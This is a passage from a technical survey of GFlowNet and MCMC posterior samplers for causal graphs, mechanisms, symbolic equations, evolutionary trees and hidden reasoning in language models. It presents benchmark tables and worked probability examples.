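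To include an experiment in the reward, we omit a variable's score in cells where the experimenter set its value, because its usual causes had no influence there. Suppose the experimenter forces A on in five new cells, and B is active in all of them. If an effect copies its cause in 90% of cells, these results have probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59 under A → B and 0.5⁵ = 0.03 under each of the other two graphs. The posterior probability of A → B rises from 44% to 94%, and that of B → A falls to 5%.

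Jain and colleagues suggest that the posterior can also help choose which experiment to run. An experiment is most informative when the sampled graphs predict different outcomes for it, but a sampler that has collapsed onto one graph of an equivalence class would produce samples that all predict the same outcome.

### Comparison with the exact posterior and simulated graphs

Deleu and colleagues scored every five-variable graph for 20 simulated problems with 100 observations each, which gave them the exact probabilities of arrows, of paths, and of one variable belonging to another's immediate neighbourhood. The sampler's estimates correlated strongly with the exact values for all three.

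For larger graphs, they compared DAG-GFlowNet with three groups of established methods:

- **Graph MCMC:** MC³ changes one arrow at a time, while Gadget moves through orderings of the variables.
- **Bootstrap:** the program resamples the data many times and runs an algorithm that returns a single answer on each copy. The two algorithms were GES, which searches for a high score, and PC, which tests for independence.
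- **Variational methods:** DiBS represents graphs by continuous numbers and penalizes cycles. BCD Nets learns an ordering of the variables together with the arrows that respect it.

The simulated graphs had 20 variables and about 40 arrows, and each of the 25 data sets had 100 observations. DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with all the other methods. It was still competitive on graphs with 50 variables, but its results varied more. Deleu and colleagues attribute this variation partly to a network that fitted the posterior poorly.

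These larger tests compare the samples with the true graph rather than with the posterior. One measure is the *structural Hamming distance* (SHD), the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to turn a sampled graph into the true one. SHD can give a collapsed sampler a better (lower) score than a perfect posterior sampler. Suppose we face many two-variable problems like the one above, and the posterior is right, so the truth is "no arrow" in 1/9 of them and each direction in 4/9. A sampler that always returns A → B has an average distance of 5/9, or 0.56, while a perfect posterior sampler averages 1 − (1/81 + 16/81 + 16/81), or 0.59.

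### The protein-signalling data

The best-known test on real data uses measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, which Sachs and colleagues published in 2005 along with a graph of 17 arrows. Deleu and colleagues used 853 cells from one experimental condition. The table also shows the *AUROC*, the chance that a random arrow from the published graph gets a higher probability than a random arrow outside it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

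| Method | Average number of arrows | SHD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC³ | 10.96 | 22.66 | 0.508 |
| Gadget | 10.59 | 21.77 | 0.479 |
| Bootstrap with GES | 11.11 | 23.07 | 0.548 |
| Bootstrap with PC | 7.83 | 20.65 | 0.520 |
| DiBS | 12.62 | 23.32 | 0.518 |
| BCD Nets | 4.14 | 18.14 | 0.510 |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 11.25 | 22.88 | 0.541 |

No method did well. A graph with no arrows would have an SHD of 17, better than every method in the table, and the AUROC values are all close to chance. The published graph may itself be incomplete, as Deleu and colleagues acknowledge, and observational data leave the direction of many arrows undetermined. The table is therefore almost useless for ranking the samplers.

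The variety of the samples is more informative. BCD Nets has the best SHD but produced only two different graphs in 1,000 samples. DiBS never produced two graphs from the same equivalence class, although the true posterior gives all graphs in a class the same probability. It also produced graphs with a cycle in 1.5% of its samples. DAG-GFlowNet covered several equivalence classes and several graphs within them, much like the two MCMC methods.

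A second test added experiments in which reagents had altered particular proteins, bringing the total to 5,400 cells. Eaton and Murphy's earlier exact calculation of the arrow probabilities had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.700 for DAG-GFlowNet and 0.665 for MC³. If the earlier work used the same prior, both samplers were far from the posterior they were meant to reproduce.

### Faster graph MCMC

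Nikzad and colleagues, who develop MCMC methods, tested DAG-GFlowNet on discrete data with its default settings. They measured the largest error in any arrow's probability, compared with exact values. DAG-GFlowNet's best runs were accurate on a benchmark with 8 variables and 1,000 observations, but not on one with 11 variables. With 17 or more variables, the program made no progress in 12 hours.

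The freezing may be a software fault, since Deleu and colleagues had run the method on 50 continuous variables. The poor accuracy on 11 variables is harder to dismiss. It occurred with ten times as many observations as in the 2022 simulations, a situation in which they expected trouble. Better settings might have helped, and the comparison deserves some caution because the developers of a rival method ran it.

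Their own sampler, Gibby, came close to the exact arrow probabilities on all four small data sets. Like MC³, it changes single arrows, but it avoids spending time on changes it would almost certainly reject. It draws at random the number of steps the chain would have stayed at the same graph, and skips them. On a network of 441 variables, this made it about 200 times faster than an efficient version of MC³. Gibby also redraws all the direct causes of some variables at once, after discarding sets of causes that contribute almost nothing to the posterior.

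Nikzad and Koivisto (2026), in *Generalizing Metropolis-Hastings for DAG Sampling*, found that even Gibby gets stuck on some large problems. Their new move works as follows:

1. Choose a random group of variables (seven to ten in these tests) and remove all arrows into them.
2. Go through the group in random order, and draw new direct causes for each variable in proportion to their score, without closing a cycle.
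3. Accept or reject the new graph with a probability that keeps the posterior as the chain's target. In the most successful version, this probability depends on how easily the old graph could be rebuilt in the *reverse* order, which favours changes that swap cause and effect.

In the two-protein problem, such a move can go from A → B to B → A without passing through "no link".

Nikzad and Koivisto ran each method ten times for just over four hours, on data sets of 10,000 observations. The table shows the largest difference between any two runs in the probability of an arrow. A value of 1.00 means an arrow had a probability near 1 in one run and near 0 in another.

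| Method | 56 variables | 223 variables | 441 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-arrow moves | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gibby, better version | 1.00 | 0.015 | 1.00 |
| New move, reverse order | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Mixture of new moves | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.019 |

The chains with single-arrow moves failed even after more than a trillion steps each, so beating MC³ is weak evidence of how a GFlowNet would compare with the best graph MCMC methods. The smallest network was also the hardest, so the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty.

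Agreement between runs is good evidence but not proof, because all ten runs started from the empty graph and could have missed the same mode. The program also limited the number of direct causes per variable to the true maximum, which a scientist wouldn't know. For the 223-variable network, it restricted larger sets of causes to 64 preselected candidates per variable, and Nikzad and Koivisto say they have no good way to limit the resulting error.

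These long runs are worthwhile if we need the posterior rather than one good graph. *Bayesian causal discovery* (2025) used MCMC samples to decide whether each arrow exists, and this was more accurate than three methods that return a single graph.

### Networks that serve many data sets

DAG-GFlowNet and MCMC both start again for every new data set. Amortized inference across data sets avoids this by training one network on simulated data to output arrow probabilities. AVICI, from 2022, was one of the first such networks, but its memory use grows quickly with the number of variables. In *CauScale*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) could not train AVICI on graphs with 500 variables. Its successor SEA divides a large graph into smaller problems, which it first analyses with classical methods.

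CauScale saves time by averaging groups of observations inside the network, after several layers have extracted information from them. It saves memory by sharing attention weights, which set how strongly one part of the input affects another, instead of storing a separate set for every row and column of the data. Peng and colleagues trained it on graphs with 10 to 500 variables and applied it to graphs with up to 1,000. Its *mean average precision*, which measures how consistently the true arrows rank above the false ones, was 99.6% on data like its training data and 84.4% on other data. It was 4 to 13,000 times faster than earlier methods. Most of the observations in its synthetic training data came from experiments on single variables, which make the arrows' directions much easier to learn.

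These figures measure how well the network recovers a simulated graph, but high average precision doesn't imply correct probabilities. Average precision depends only on the ranking, so it would stay the same if the network ranked everything in the same order but made all its probabilities far too extreme.

CauScale also returns a separate probability distribution for each pair of variables, which contains less information than a posterior over whole graphs. Suppose the data leave only the three equivalent graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, each with probability 1/3. Then A → B and C → B each have probability 1/3. If we draw the two arrows independently, we get A → B ← C in 1/9 of the samples, even though the data have ruled it out. With more variables, independent draws can also form cycles. The separate probabilities are enough for questions about single arrows, but predicting the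 effect of an experiment usually requires complete graphs.

The *Bayesian Causal Neural Process* (2024) is closer to a posterior sampler. It learns a prior from simulated data and adjusts the posterior when given new data, according to *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026).

Networks of this kind rely on the assumptions built into their training data. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) reports that its method clearly beat two older ones on synthetic data. On measurements from a physical test device, it did slightly worse than the PC algorithm, which dates from 2000 or earlier. The paper suggests that the relationships in its training data didn't match those in the device.

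### Graph sizes and how researchers checked them

The size of graph a method can handle means little without the check behind it:

| Method | Variables | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every graph | 5 | Exact |
| Exact algorithms for arrow probabilities | About 25 | Exact |
| DAG-GFlowNet (2022) | 50 | Distance to the true simulated graph |
| Gibby (2025) | 223 | Agreement between five runs |
| Nikzad and Koivisto (2026) | 441 | Agreement between ten runs |
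| CauScale (2026) | 1,000 | Ranking of the true simulated arrows |

The exact algorithms can also draw fair samples of whole graphs, so with up to about 25 variables and a standard score, there is little reason to train a network for a single data set. Studies of GFlowNets have often used fewer variables than that. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* compared three training methods on graphs with five to eight variables and found that none was consistently best.

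Better software has removed part of the obstacle. Tiapkin and colleagues raised the training speed for causal graphs from 0.73 updates per second with an older library to 58, which cuts the time for 100,000 updates from 38 hours to half an hour. This makes larger experiments practical, but the network still has to fit the sharp peaks of a posterior based on many observations.

### Hidden causes, wrong likelihoods and missing data

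Even an exact posterior can give wrong predictions if the list of graphs or the likelihood is wrong. DAG-GFlowNet and CauScale both assume no hidden common causes. Suppose the two proteins agree in 90% of cells because an unmeasured third protein drives both. After a thousand cells, the sampler would rule out "no link" and predict, as in the original example, that B becomes active in 70% of cells when a drug switches A on. The correct figure is 50%, because A has no effect on B.

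The laboratory could find the mistake by forcing A in some cells and B in others, but not by collecting more observations of the same kind. If neither protein responds to the other, even though their values agree in undisturbed cells, none of the three graphs fits all the data. The sampler would still return three probabilities that add up to 1, so someone has to check separately how well the best graph fits.

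The likelihood can also make assumptions that don't fit the data. The BGe score, for example, assumes linear effects. If B is high whenever A is either very low or very high, the two may have no linear relation, and the score would increasingly favour "no arrow" as the data grow. Dividing each measurement into levels such as low, medium and high, and using the BDe score, would reveal the connection, but this loses detail and requires more data. A variable with four direct causes at three levels each has 81 combinations of causes, and the data must provide information about each.

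In the protein test, Deleu and colleagues assumed that each reagent acts on one known protein, but they note that real reagents may affect several. A graph without cycles also cannot represent feedback, such as two proteins that regulate each other.

Finally, the simple formulas for the scores apply only when the table has no missing values, and deleting the incomplete rows can add false arrows. Suppose A and B are unrelated and each is active in half of all cells, but the instrument fails to record cells where both are inactive. In the remaining cells, B is active half the time when A is active, and always when A is inactive. With enough cells, even a perfect sampler would sample graphs with an arrow between A and B.

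## Sampling richer theories: mechanisms, equations and trees

A causal graph shows which variables influence which, but not how strongly or in what way. To predict what a drug does to B, the protein laboratory needs both the arrow A → B and its *mechanism*, the rule that B copies A in 90% of cells. DAG-GFlowNet samples only the arrows, which limits it to mechanisms that can be averaged over with a simple formula when computing the reward. A sampler that also samples the mechanism avoids this limit, because it scores one mechanism at a time.

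### One network for the graph and its mechanisms

*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) introduced JSP-GFN, which first builds a graph G arrow by arrow. When it stops adding arrows, it draws the numbers θ that describe the mechanisms, such as effect strengths or the weights of small neural networks. The reward is R(G,θ) = P(D|G,θ)P(θ|G)P(G), where D is the data.

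A graph without its numbers is not a finished theory, so DAG-GFlowNet's balance condition no longer applies. JSP-GFN instead compares a theory on G with a theory on G′, which has one more arrow:

$$\frac{P_F(G'\mid G)\,R(G,\theta)}{P_F(\theta\mid G)}=\frac{P_B(G\mid G')\,R(G',\theta')}{P_F(\theta'\mid G')}$$

Here P_F(θ|G) is the density of θ multiplied by the probability of stopping at G. The paper proves that if the condition holds for every such pair, the network samples each theory in proportion to its reward.

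In the two-variable case from the previous section, the graph without an arrow had a reward of 1 and each one-arrow graph had a reward of 4. Suppose an effect is either weak or strong, and the reward of 4 is the sum of 1 for a weak effect and 3 for a strong one. From the empty graph, the network stops with probability 1/9 and adds X → Y with probability 4/9. For a strong effect, the condition is (4/9 × 1) / (1/9) = (1 × 3) / P_F(strong), so the network should choose "strong" with probability 3/4. The theory that X strongly affects Y then has probability 4/9 × 3/4 = 3/9, which is its reward divided by Z.

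Real strengths are continuous, and JSP-GFN draws them from a Gaussian. A Gaussian approximates the posterior poorly when the mechanisms are neural networks. For example, reordering a network's five hidden units gives 120 settings of θ that compute the same function, so the posterior has many peaks. Missing these copies is harmless because they all make the same predictions, but a Gaussian can also miss settings that fit the data equally well and make different predictions.

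Sampling θ helps with large data sets. Once θ is fixed, the log-likelihood is a sum over independent observations, so the program can estimate it from a random subset. Deleu and colleagues prove that using this estimate leaves the average gradient unchanged.

### Alternating a GFlowNet with variational updates

Nishikawa-Toomey, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes*, keep the GFlowNet for graphs only. Their method, VBG, pairs it with a Gaussian *q*(θ|G) over linear effect strengths and improves the two in turn. With the Gaussian fixed, the GFlowNet trains on DAG-GFlowNet's balance condition with a new reward:

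$$\log\tilde R(G)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\big[w\log P(D\mid G,\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta\mid G)\,\|\,P(\theta\mid G)\big)+\log P(G)$$

With *w* = 1, this step raises the evidence lower bound. The experiments used *w* = 0.1 to keep the posterior from collapsing onto a single graph. But this is roughly equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power 0.1, so a graph that makes the data 1,000 times as likely gets only about twice the reward. The GFlowNet is therefore trained to sample from a much flatter distribution than the posterior.

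In the other step, the program samples graphs from the GFlowNet and recomputes the Gaussian. If Y has one possible cause X, and the prior for the strength has mean 0 and variance σ₀², the new variance *v* and mean *m* are

$$\frac1v=\frac1{\sigma_0^2}+\frac{p\sum x^2}{\sigma^2}\qquad\qquad m=\frac{v\,p\sum xy}{\sigma^2}$$

where σ² is the noise variance and *p* is the probability of the arrow X → Y. With *p* = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian regression. With *p* = 4/9, both variances equal to 1 and both sums equal to 9, it gives a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2. For graphs that contain the arrow, the correct values are 0.9 and 0.1.

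VBG also gives an arrow the same strength in every graph that contains it. Suppose A affects C only through B. The strength of A → C should then be sizeable in a graph where A is the only cause of C, but near zero in a graph where B is also a cause. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues suspect that this sharing biases both the strengths and the graph probabilities.

### Which of the two is more accurate

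With five variables and linear effects, one can compute the exact posterior over all 29,281 graphs, and Deleu and colleagues computed it for 20 data sets of 100 observations each. The last column is the average negative log-density of the sampled effect strengths under the exact posterior, so lower is better.

| Method | Error in arrow probabilities | Correlation with exact values | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
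| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 0.998 | −4.9 |
| BCD Nets | 0.215 | 0.819 | 70 |
| VBG | 0.237 | 0.816 | 124 |
| DiBS | 0.312 | 0.737 | 9,490 |
| MCMC over graphs and strengths | 0.357 | 0.067 | 539 |

JSP-GFN is clearly the best here. The MCMC result is not very informative, because a correlation of 0.067 on five variables means the chain never got near the posterior.

The two papers report conflicting results for 20 variables. In the JSP-GFN paper, JSP-GFN predicted held-out observations better than every other method when effects were linear. In the VBG paper, VBG beat JSP-GFN on all measures with 20 variables, and JSP-GFN also did poorly with 50. The papers share several authors, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the difference. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues suggest that it comes from the simulated data. The JSP-GFN tests drew effect strengths from a standard normal distribution, so many were close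 to zero, whereas the VBG tests used only strengths with absolute values between 0.5 and 2. They speculate that the larger values made JSP-GFN's training unstable. In the VBG tests, GES on resampled data, an older method without a neural network, predicted held-out observations best for every number of variables tested.

On real data, JSP-GFN can use mechanisms that VBG's formulas don't cover. With neural mechanisms for 11 proteins, its loss on held-out experiments was 26,790, slightly worse than the 25,780 of the better MCMC method. For 61 genes, its loss was 265,100, against 1,073,000 for MCMC. But on the full protein data, JSP-GFN underestimated the probabilities of its samples, and log-probability did not rise one for one with log-reward. With only 100 of the 4,200 measurements, the relationship was much closer to one for one. DAG-GFlowNet had the same difficulty with large data sets.

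### From sampled theories to predictions

In the two-variable case, X → Y and Y → X each have a posterior probability of 4/9, and "no arrow" has 1/9. Changing X alters Y only under the first graph, so

$$P(\text{changing }X\text{ alters }Y\mid D)=\tfrac49\times1+\tfrac49\times0+\tfrac19\times0=\tfrac49 .$$

With more variables, X may also affect Y through intermediate ones, so we count every sampled graph with a directed path from X to Y. A thousand fair samples would typically give the probability that X affects Y to within about 0.016.

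Sampled mechanisms also let us predict the size of the change. Suppose raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.5 if the effect is weak (probability 1/9) and by 2 if it is strong (probability 3/9). The predicted average rise is then 1/9 × 0.5 + 3/9 × 2, or about 0.72. But the most probable outcome, with probability 5/9, is no change, which someone choosing a dose would want to know.

If there are many questions, a second network can learn to output these averages directly:

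1. Draw a theory from the sampler.
2. Pick a question, such as whether changing X alters Y, and work out the answer under that theory.
3. Give the network the question but not the theory, and penalize it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer.

The answer is "yes" for 4/9 of the sampled theories. If the network gives "yes" a probability *f*, its average penalty is −(4/9) log *f* − (5/9) log(1 − *f*). This is lowest at *f* = 4/9, where it is 0.687, compared with 1.33 at *f* = 0.9. For numerical answers, the network can be trained with squared error, which is minimized by the mean of the sampled answers. The inference machine proposed for Scientist AI could learn this way from its world model's samples.

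The probability that X affects Y can also be calculated from partition functions. The theories in which X affects Y have a total reward of 4, and all theories together have 9, so the probability is 4/9. A GFlowNet that takes a condition as an extra input, and learns the total reward Z of the theories that satisfy it, could estimate this probability by dividing its estimate of Z for the theories in which X affects Y by its estimate for all theories.

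Either way, the sampler's errors carry over. If the sampler never produced Y → X, only rewards of 4 and 1 would remain, and a perfectly trained second network would output 4/5. The JSP-GFN and VBG papers both average over samples instead of training such a network.

### Symbolic equations

*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that fits a table of numbers. *GFN-SR* (Li, Marinescu and Musslick, 2023) treats a formula as a tree of symbols. For *x* + sin *x*, the plus sign is at the top, with *x* and sin below it. The network adds symbols in a fixed order, so each tree has exactly one trajectory.

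The symbols are six functions, four arithmetic operations, the variables and a placeholder for constants. With one variable, they can form 3,782 trees with up to two levels below the top symbol, about 57 million with up to three, and about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ with up to four. GFN-SR's rules exclude some of these trees, such as those with a sine inside a cosine.

How often GFN-SR samples a formula does not equal the formula's posterior probability. Its reward is 1/(1 + RMSE), where RMSE is the formula's root mean squared error, rather than a prior times a likelihood. With 20 measurements and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, a formula with an error of 0.10 makes the data about 80 times as likely as one with an error of 0.12, but its reward is only 2% higher. An adjustment during training raises this difference to only 3 or 4%. GFN-SR also fits each constant to its best value instead of sampling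 it.

The main baseline was *deep symbolic regression* (DSR), which uses reinforcement learning to find high-reward formulas. Each method evaluated about 25 million formulas per run. DSR had the lower error on six of 12 standard noise-free problems and GFN-SR on two. Both reached zero error on the other four. GFN-SR did better with noisy data. The next table shows how often each method, including the MCMC method BSR, recovered the correct formula in 20 runs.

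| Correct formula | BSR | DSR | GFN-SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ + x² + x | 30% | 75% | 100% |
| sin x · (√x + eˣ) | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| log(x + 1) | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.5x | 90% | 40% | 95% |
| x² − 4x + 3 | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 4(1 − √x) | 75% | 90% | 85% |

Li and colleagues judged GFN-SR by its most frequent formulas, while a competitor succeeded if any formula on its list of best trade-offs was correct. The improvement is impressive, but recovering the correct formula is a questionable test for a posterior sampler. The data for log(x + 1) covered only values of *x* between −0.1 and 0.1, where the function differs from *x* by less than the noise, so a sampler with a sensible prior might well produce *x* more often.

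### Evolutionary trees

Biologists infer from DNA how species branched off from common ancestors. For *n* species, there are (2n − 5)!! possible unrooted branching trees, which is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 5. Five species have 15 possible trees, 27 have about 5.8 × 10³¹, and 64 have about 10¹⁰³.

*PhyloGFN* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) starts with each species as a separate tree and repeatedly joins two trees under a common ancestor. With 64 species there are 2,016 possible first joins, so each choice is manageable even though the space of possible trees is enormous. The network also samples the lengths of the new branches, which represent the amount of genetic change. The reward is a true prior times likelihood.

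They tested PhyloGFN on eight real data sets with 27 to 64 species. The baselines included MrBayes, the standard MCMC program, and two variational methods, GeoPhy and VBPI-GNN. VBPI-GNN can only produce trees assembled from a collection prepared in advance. The table shows log evidence estimates for four of the data sets. The last two columns show results for versions of PhyloGFN that draw branch lengths from fixed bins and from a continuous distribution, respectively.

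| Species | MrBayes | VBPI-GNN | GeoPhy | PhyloGFN, bins | PhyloGFN, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | −7,108.42 | −7,108.41 | −7,111.55 | −7,108.95 | −7,108.40 |
| 50 | −6,724.07 | −6,724.37 | −6,733.91 | −6,730.68 | −6,724.17 |
| 59 | −37,332.76 | −37,332.04 | −37,350.77 | −37,359.96 | −37,331.89 |
| 64 | −8,649.88 | −8,650.65 | −8,660.48 | −8,654.76 | −8,650.46 |

The continuous version's estimates were within 0.9 of MrBayes's on all eight data sets. This is good evidence that it found the main body of the posterior, but missing half of the probability would lower an estimate by only 0.69. MrBayes's own estimates for the 59-species data had a standard deviation of 2.42, so the comparison could not detect a difference that small on that data set.

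Zhou and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities from the binned version of PhyloGFN with the exact log of prior times likelihood, using trees that VBPI-GNN had generated. When half of the steps in generating the trees were chosen at random, PhyloGFN's correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97, against 0.46 to 0.77 for VBPI-GNN. On the most probable trees, each method had the higher correlation on four data sets, and PhyloGFN's correlation for the 59 species was only 0.62. Poor trees matter because there are so many that together they can affect the probability of a particular branch.

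Exploration during training was essential. On the smallest data set, training only on the network's own samples left the estimate about 200 below MrBayes's, while adding random steps brought it to within 1.5. Fully training the binned version took 63 to 190 hours per data set, and each new set of species requires a new network.

### Structural forms

Kemp and Tenenbaum proposed in 2008 that people organize knowledge by choosing both a form, such as a tree for animals or a ring for colours, and an arrangement of objects within it. They defined a posterior over these structures. Even with one object per position, ten objects can form 1,814,400 chains, 181,440 rings, or 2,027,025 branching trees with the objects at the tips.

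Kemp and Tenenbaum searched for probable structures with hand-crafted rules, which do not guarantee samples from the posterior. In *Amortizing Structure Discovery with Generative Flow Networks*, Guerra, Palaparthi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a GFlowNet to sample from the same posterior. They report benefits in scalability and simplicity from preliminary results on synthetic data, but their one-page abstract gives no measurements.

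### Known posteriors and predictive fit

Only the two causal samplers have published comparisons with a fully known posterior, and only for five variables:

| Sampler | Exact posterior | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | Five variables | Fit to held-out data, up to 61 variables |
| VBG | Five variables | Fit to held-out data and distance to the true graph, up to 50 variables |
| PhyloGFN | None | MrBayes's evidence estimates; correlation with prior × likelihood |
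| GFN-SR | None | Fit to data; recovery of the correct formula |
| Structural forms | None | No measurements published |

Even the five-variable tests leave out part of the difficulty, because both papers assumed that all variables have the same known noise variance. With linear effects, this assumption makes the direction of every arrow identifiable from enough observations, so the samplers did not have to split probability evenly between equivalent graphs.

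Predictive fit is a weaker check when causal directions are ambiguous. In the two-variable case, a sampler that always returned X → Y would predict new observations of the undisturbed system about as well as the correct posterior, but it would imply that changing X is certain to alter Y. Held-out experiments, like those in JSP-GFN's protein test, can reveal this error.

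## Sampling hidden reasoning steps in language models

A hypothesis can also be a piece of text. A language model gives any text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its *tokens* (words or parts of words), each given the tokens before it. This makes it easy to continue a text but hard to fill a gap in one.

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, give the example of a story that begins with "The cat was hungry" and ends with "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry". Call the beginning X, the ending Y and the missing middle Z. (Z is a text here, as in the papers on language models, and not the partition function.) Suppose only three middles are possible, with these invented probabilities:

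| Middle Z | p(Z\|X) | p(Y\|X,Z) | Product | p(Z\|X,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ate a mouse | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| She meowed at the door | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| She chased a bird | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.3 |

The last column is the posterior over middles:

$$p(Z\mid X,Y)=\frac{p(X,Z,Y)}{\sum_{Z'}p(X,Z',Y)}\;\propto\;p(X,Z,Y)$$

Given only the beginning, a model writes "ate" after "She" with probability 0.2, but the correct probability given the ending is 0.6. Computing the correct probability requires the likelihood of the ending after every middle that starts with "She ate". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible middles of ten tokens. The model can quickly score any one of them but cannot sum over them all, which is the same difficulty as with causal graphs. Putting the ending in the prompt and asking for a middle may not produce samples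 from p(Z|X,Y), because the model would write what usually follows such a request.

Reasoning has the same structure if X is a question, Y its answer and Z the steps between them. The probability of the answer is a sum over all possible sequences of steps, p(Y|X) = Σ p(Z|X) p(Y|X,Z), and the posterior p(Z|X,Y) gives more probability to steps that are plausible given the question and make the answer likely.

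### A language model as the forward policy

Hu and colleagues start with two copies of a pretrained language model. One stays frozen and supplies the reward. The other is the forward policy *q*, and training changes it through a small set of added weights. Each round works as follows:

1. The policy writes a text Z one token at a time until it chooses to stop.
2. The frozen model computes the reward R(Z) = p(X,Z,Y).
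3. The program adds texts from a version of the policy with more or less random choices, and from a replay buffer.
4. A modified subtrajectory balance loss updates the policy.

Text written from left to right has only one construction order. The state "She ate" can only come from "She", so the backward policy always has probability 1 and the path-counting error cannot occur.

Writing can stop after any token, so the policy needs no separate network for the flows. As in DAG-GFlowNet, the flow through a partial text equals its reward divided by the probability of stopping there. Substituting this into subtrajectory balance, with equal weight for all pieces, gives

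$$\mathcal L(Z)=\sum_{0\le i<j\le n}\left(\log\frac{R(z_{1:i})\,\prod_{k=i+1}^{j}q(z_k\mid z_{1:k-1})\;q(\text{stop}\mid z_{1:j})}{R(z_{1:j})\;q(\text{stop}\mid z_{1:i})}\right)^2$$

where z₁:ᵢ is the text up to token *i*. Suppose the only middles are "She slept", with a reward of 1, and "She slept soundly", with a reward of 3. After "She slept", the policy should stop with probability 1/4 and add "soundly" with probability 3/4. The ratio in the loss is then (1 × 3/4 × 1) / (3 × 1/4) = 1, so the loss is zero.

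The policy receives both X and Y when filling story gaps, but only X when answering questions, because the answer to a new question is unknown. The training reward for questions still includes Y. At test time, the policy samples several reasoning texts, the language model answers after each one, and the final answer is typically chosen by majority vote. Hu and colleagues describe this as Bayesian averaging, but averaging over reasoning drawn from the original model, p(Z|X), would only return that model's own p(Y|X). Any improvement in the averaged prediction must therefore come from the answers used in training.

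### The experiments of 2023

In a preliminary test with a known target distribution, Hu and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J for a uniformly random integer between 0 and 100. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. PPO taught the model to produce valid numbers but left their frequencies skewed, because its objective does not favor rare numbers when all valid numbers earn the same reward.

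The first main experiment was sentence continuation with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The reward was p(Z|X) raised to a power above 1, which favours likely sentences. The usual practice is to sharpen the choice of each token instead. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40%, and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has one. With a power of 4, sharpening complete texts gives B a probability of 99.5%, whereas sharpening each token gives it 16%. Hu and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from web pages and drew eight sentences per prompt. At the stronger settings, the best of the eight was more likely under GPT-2 than the best from diverse beam search, the strongest competing search method. Beam search matched this result with five times the compute, but its sentences were less varied.

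In *story infilling*, the model had to write the fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. None of the pretrained models gave plausible stories a high probability, so Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (about 0.8 billion parameters) on the full training set and used the result as the reward model. They then trained the policy on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others. Its sentences scored 0.184 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.094 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.081 for prompting. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the completed stories 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7 and 2.4 for the baselines and 4.3 for the original stories.

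The third task was to classify sentences about films as objective or subjective, using GPT-J and very few labelled examples. The hidden text Z was a reason of up to five tokens, and each answer came from a vote over ten sampled reasons. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Method | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
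| GFlowNet | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised fine-tuning | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |
| GFlowNet without initial reasons in the buffer | 64.7 | 68.7 | 77.0 |

The advantage disappeared with 50 examples, and it depended on first filling the replay buffer with reasons the model had written after being given the answer. The sampled reasons were also poor explanations. The most common one for subjective sentences was that the text was "about a movie review", which was the fifth most common for objective ones.

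The last task was *arithmetic*, again with GPT-J. The problems required adding and subtracting three or four numbers, and the model could use a calculator that handled two at a time. Training used 1,000 questions with answers and 50 demonstrations with complete steps. Problems with five numbers tested whether the method generalized.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
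| 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet without demonstrations | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

These are the strongest results in the paper, but the policy could not find good steps by itself. Without demonstrations, it did worse than the untrained model with 20 examples in its prompt (last row).

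The experiments are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-2 and GPT-J are tiny by current standards and the reasoning texts in the last two tasks were at most 20 tokens long. In their conference slides, Hu and colleagues list slow training, difficult exploration and the need for a separate model for each task among the method's limitations.

### Longer reasoning and other ways to sample it

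Later work applied GFlowNet training to mathematics, to finding prompts that make a model misbehave, and to writing prompts for image generators, according to an overview in *GFlowPO* (2026). *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (Sun, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the 2023 method. Its system for answering questions about images is built on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reasoning texts had about 1,000 tokens, and the loss needs a reward after each token. Sun and colleagues computed the log-reward only after every eighth token and interpolated linearly between those values, so a text of 1,000 tokens needed about 125 reward computations.

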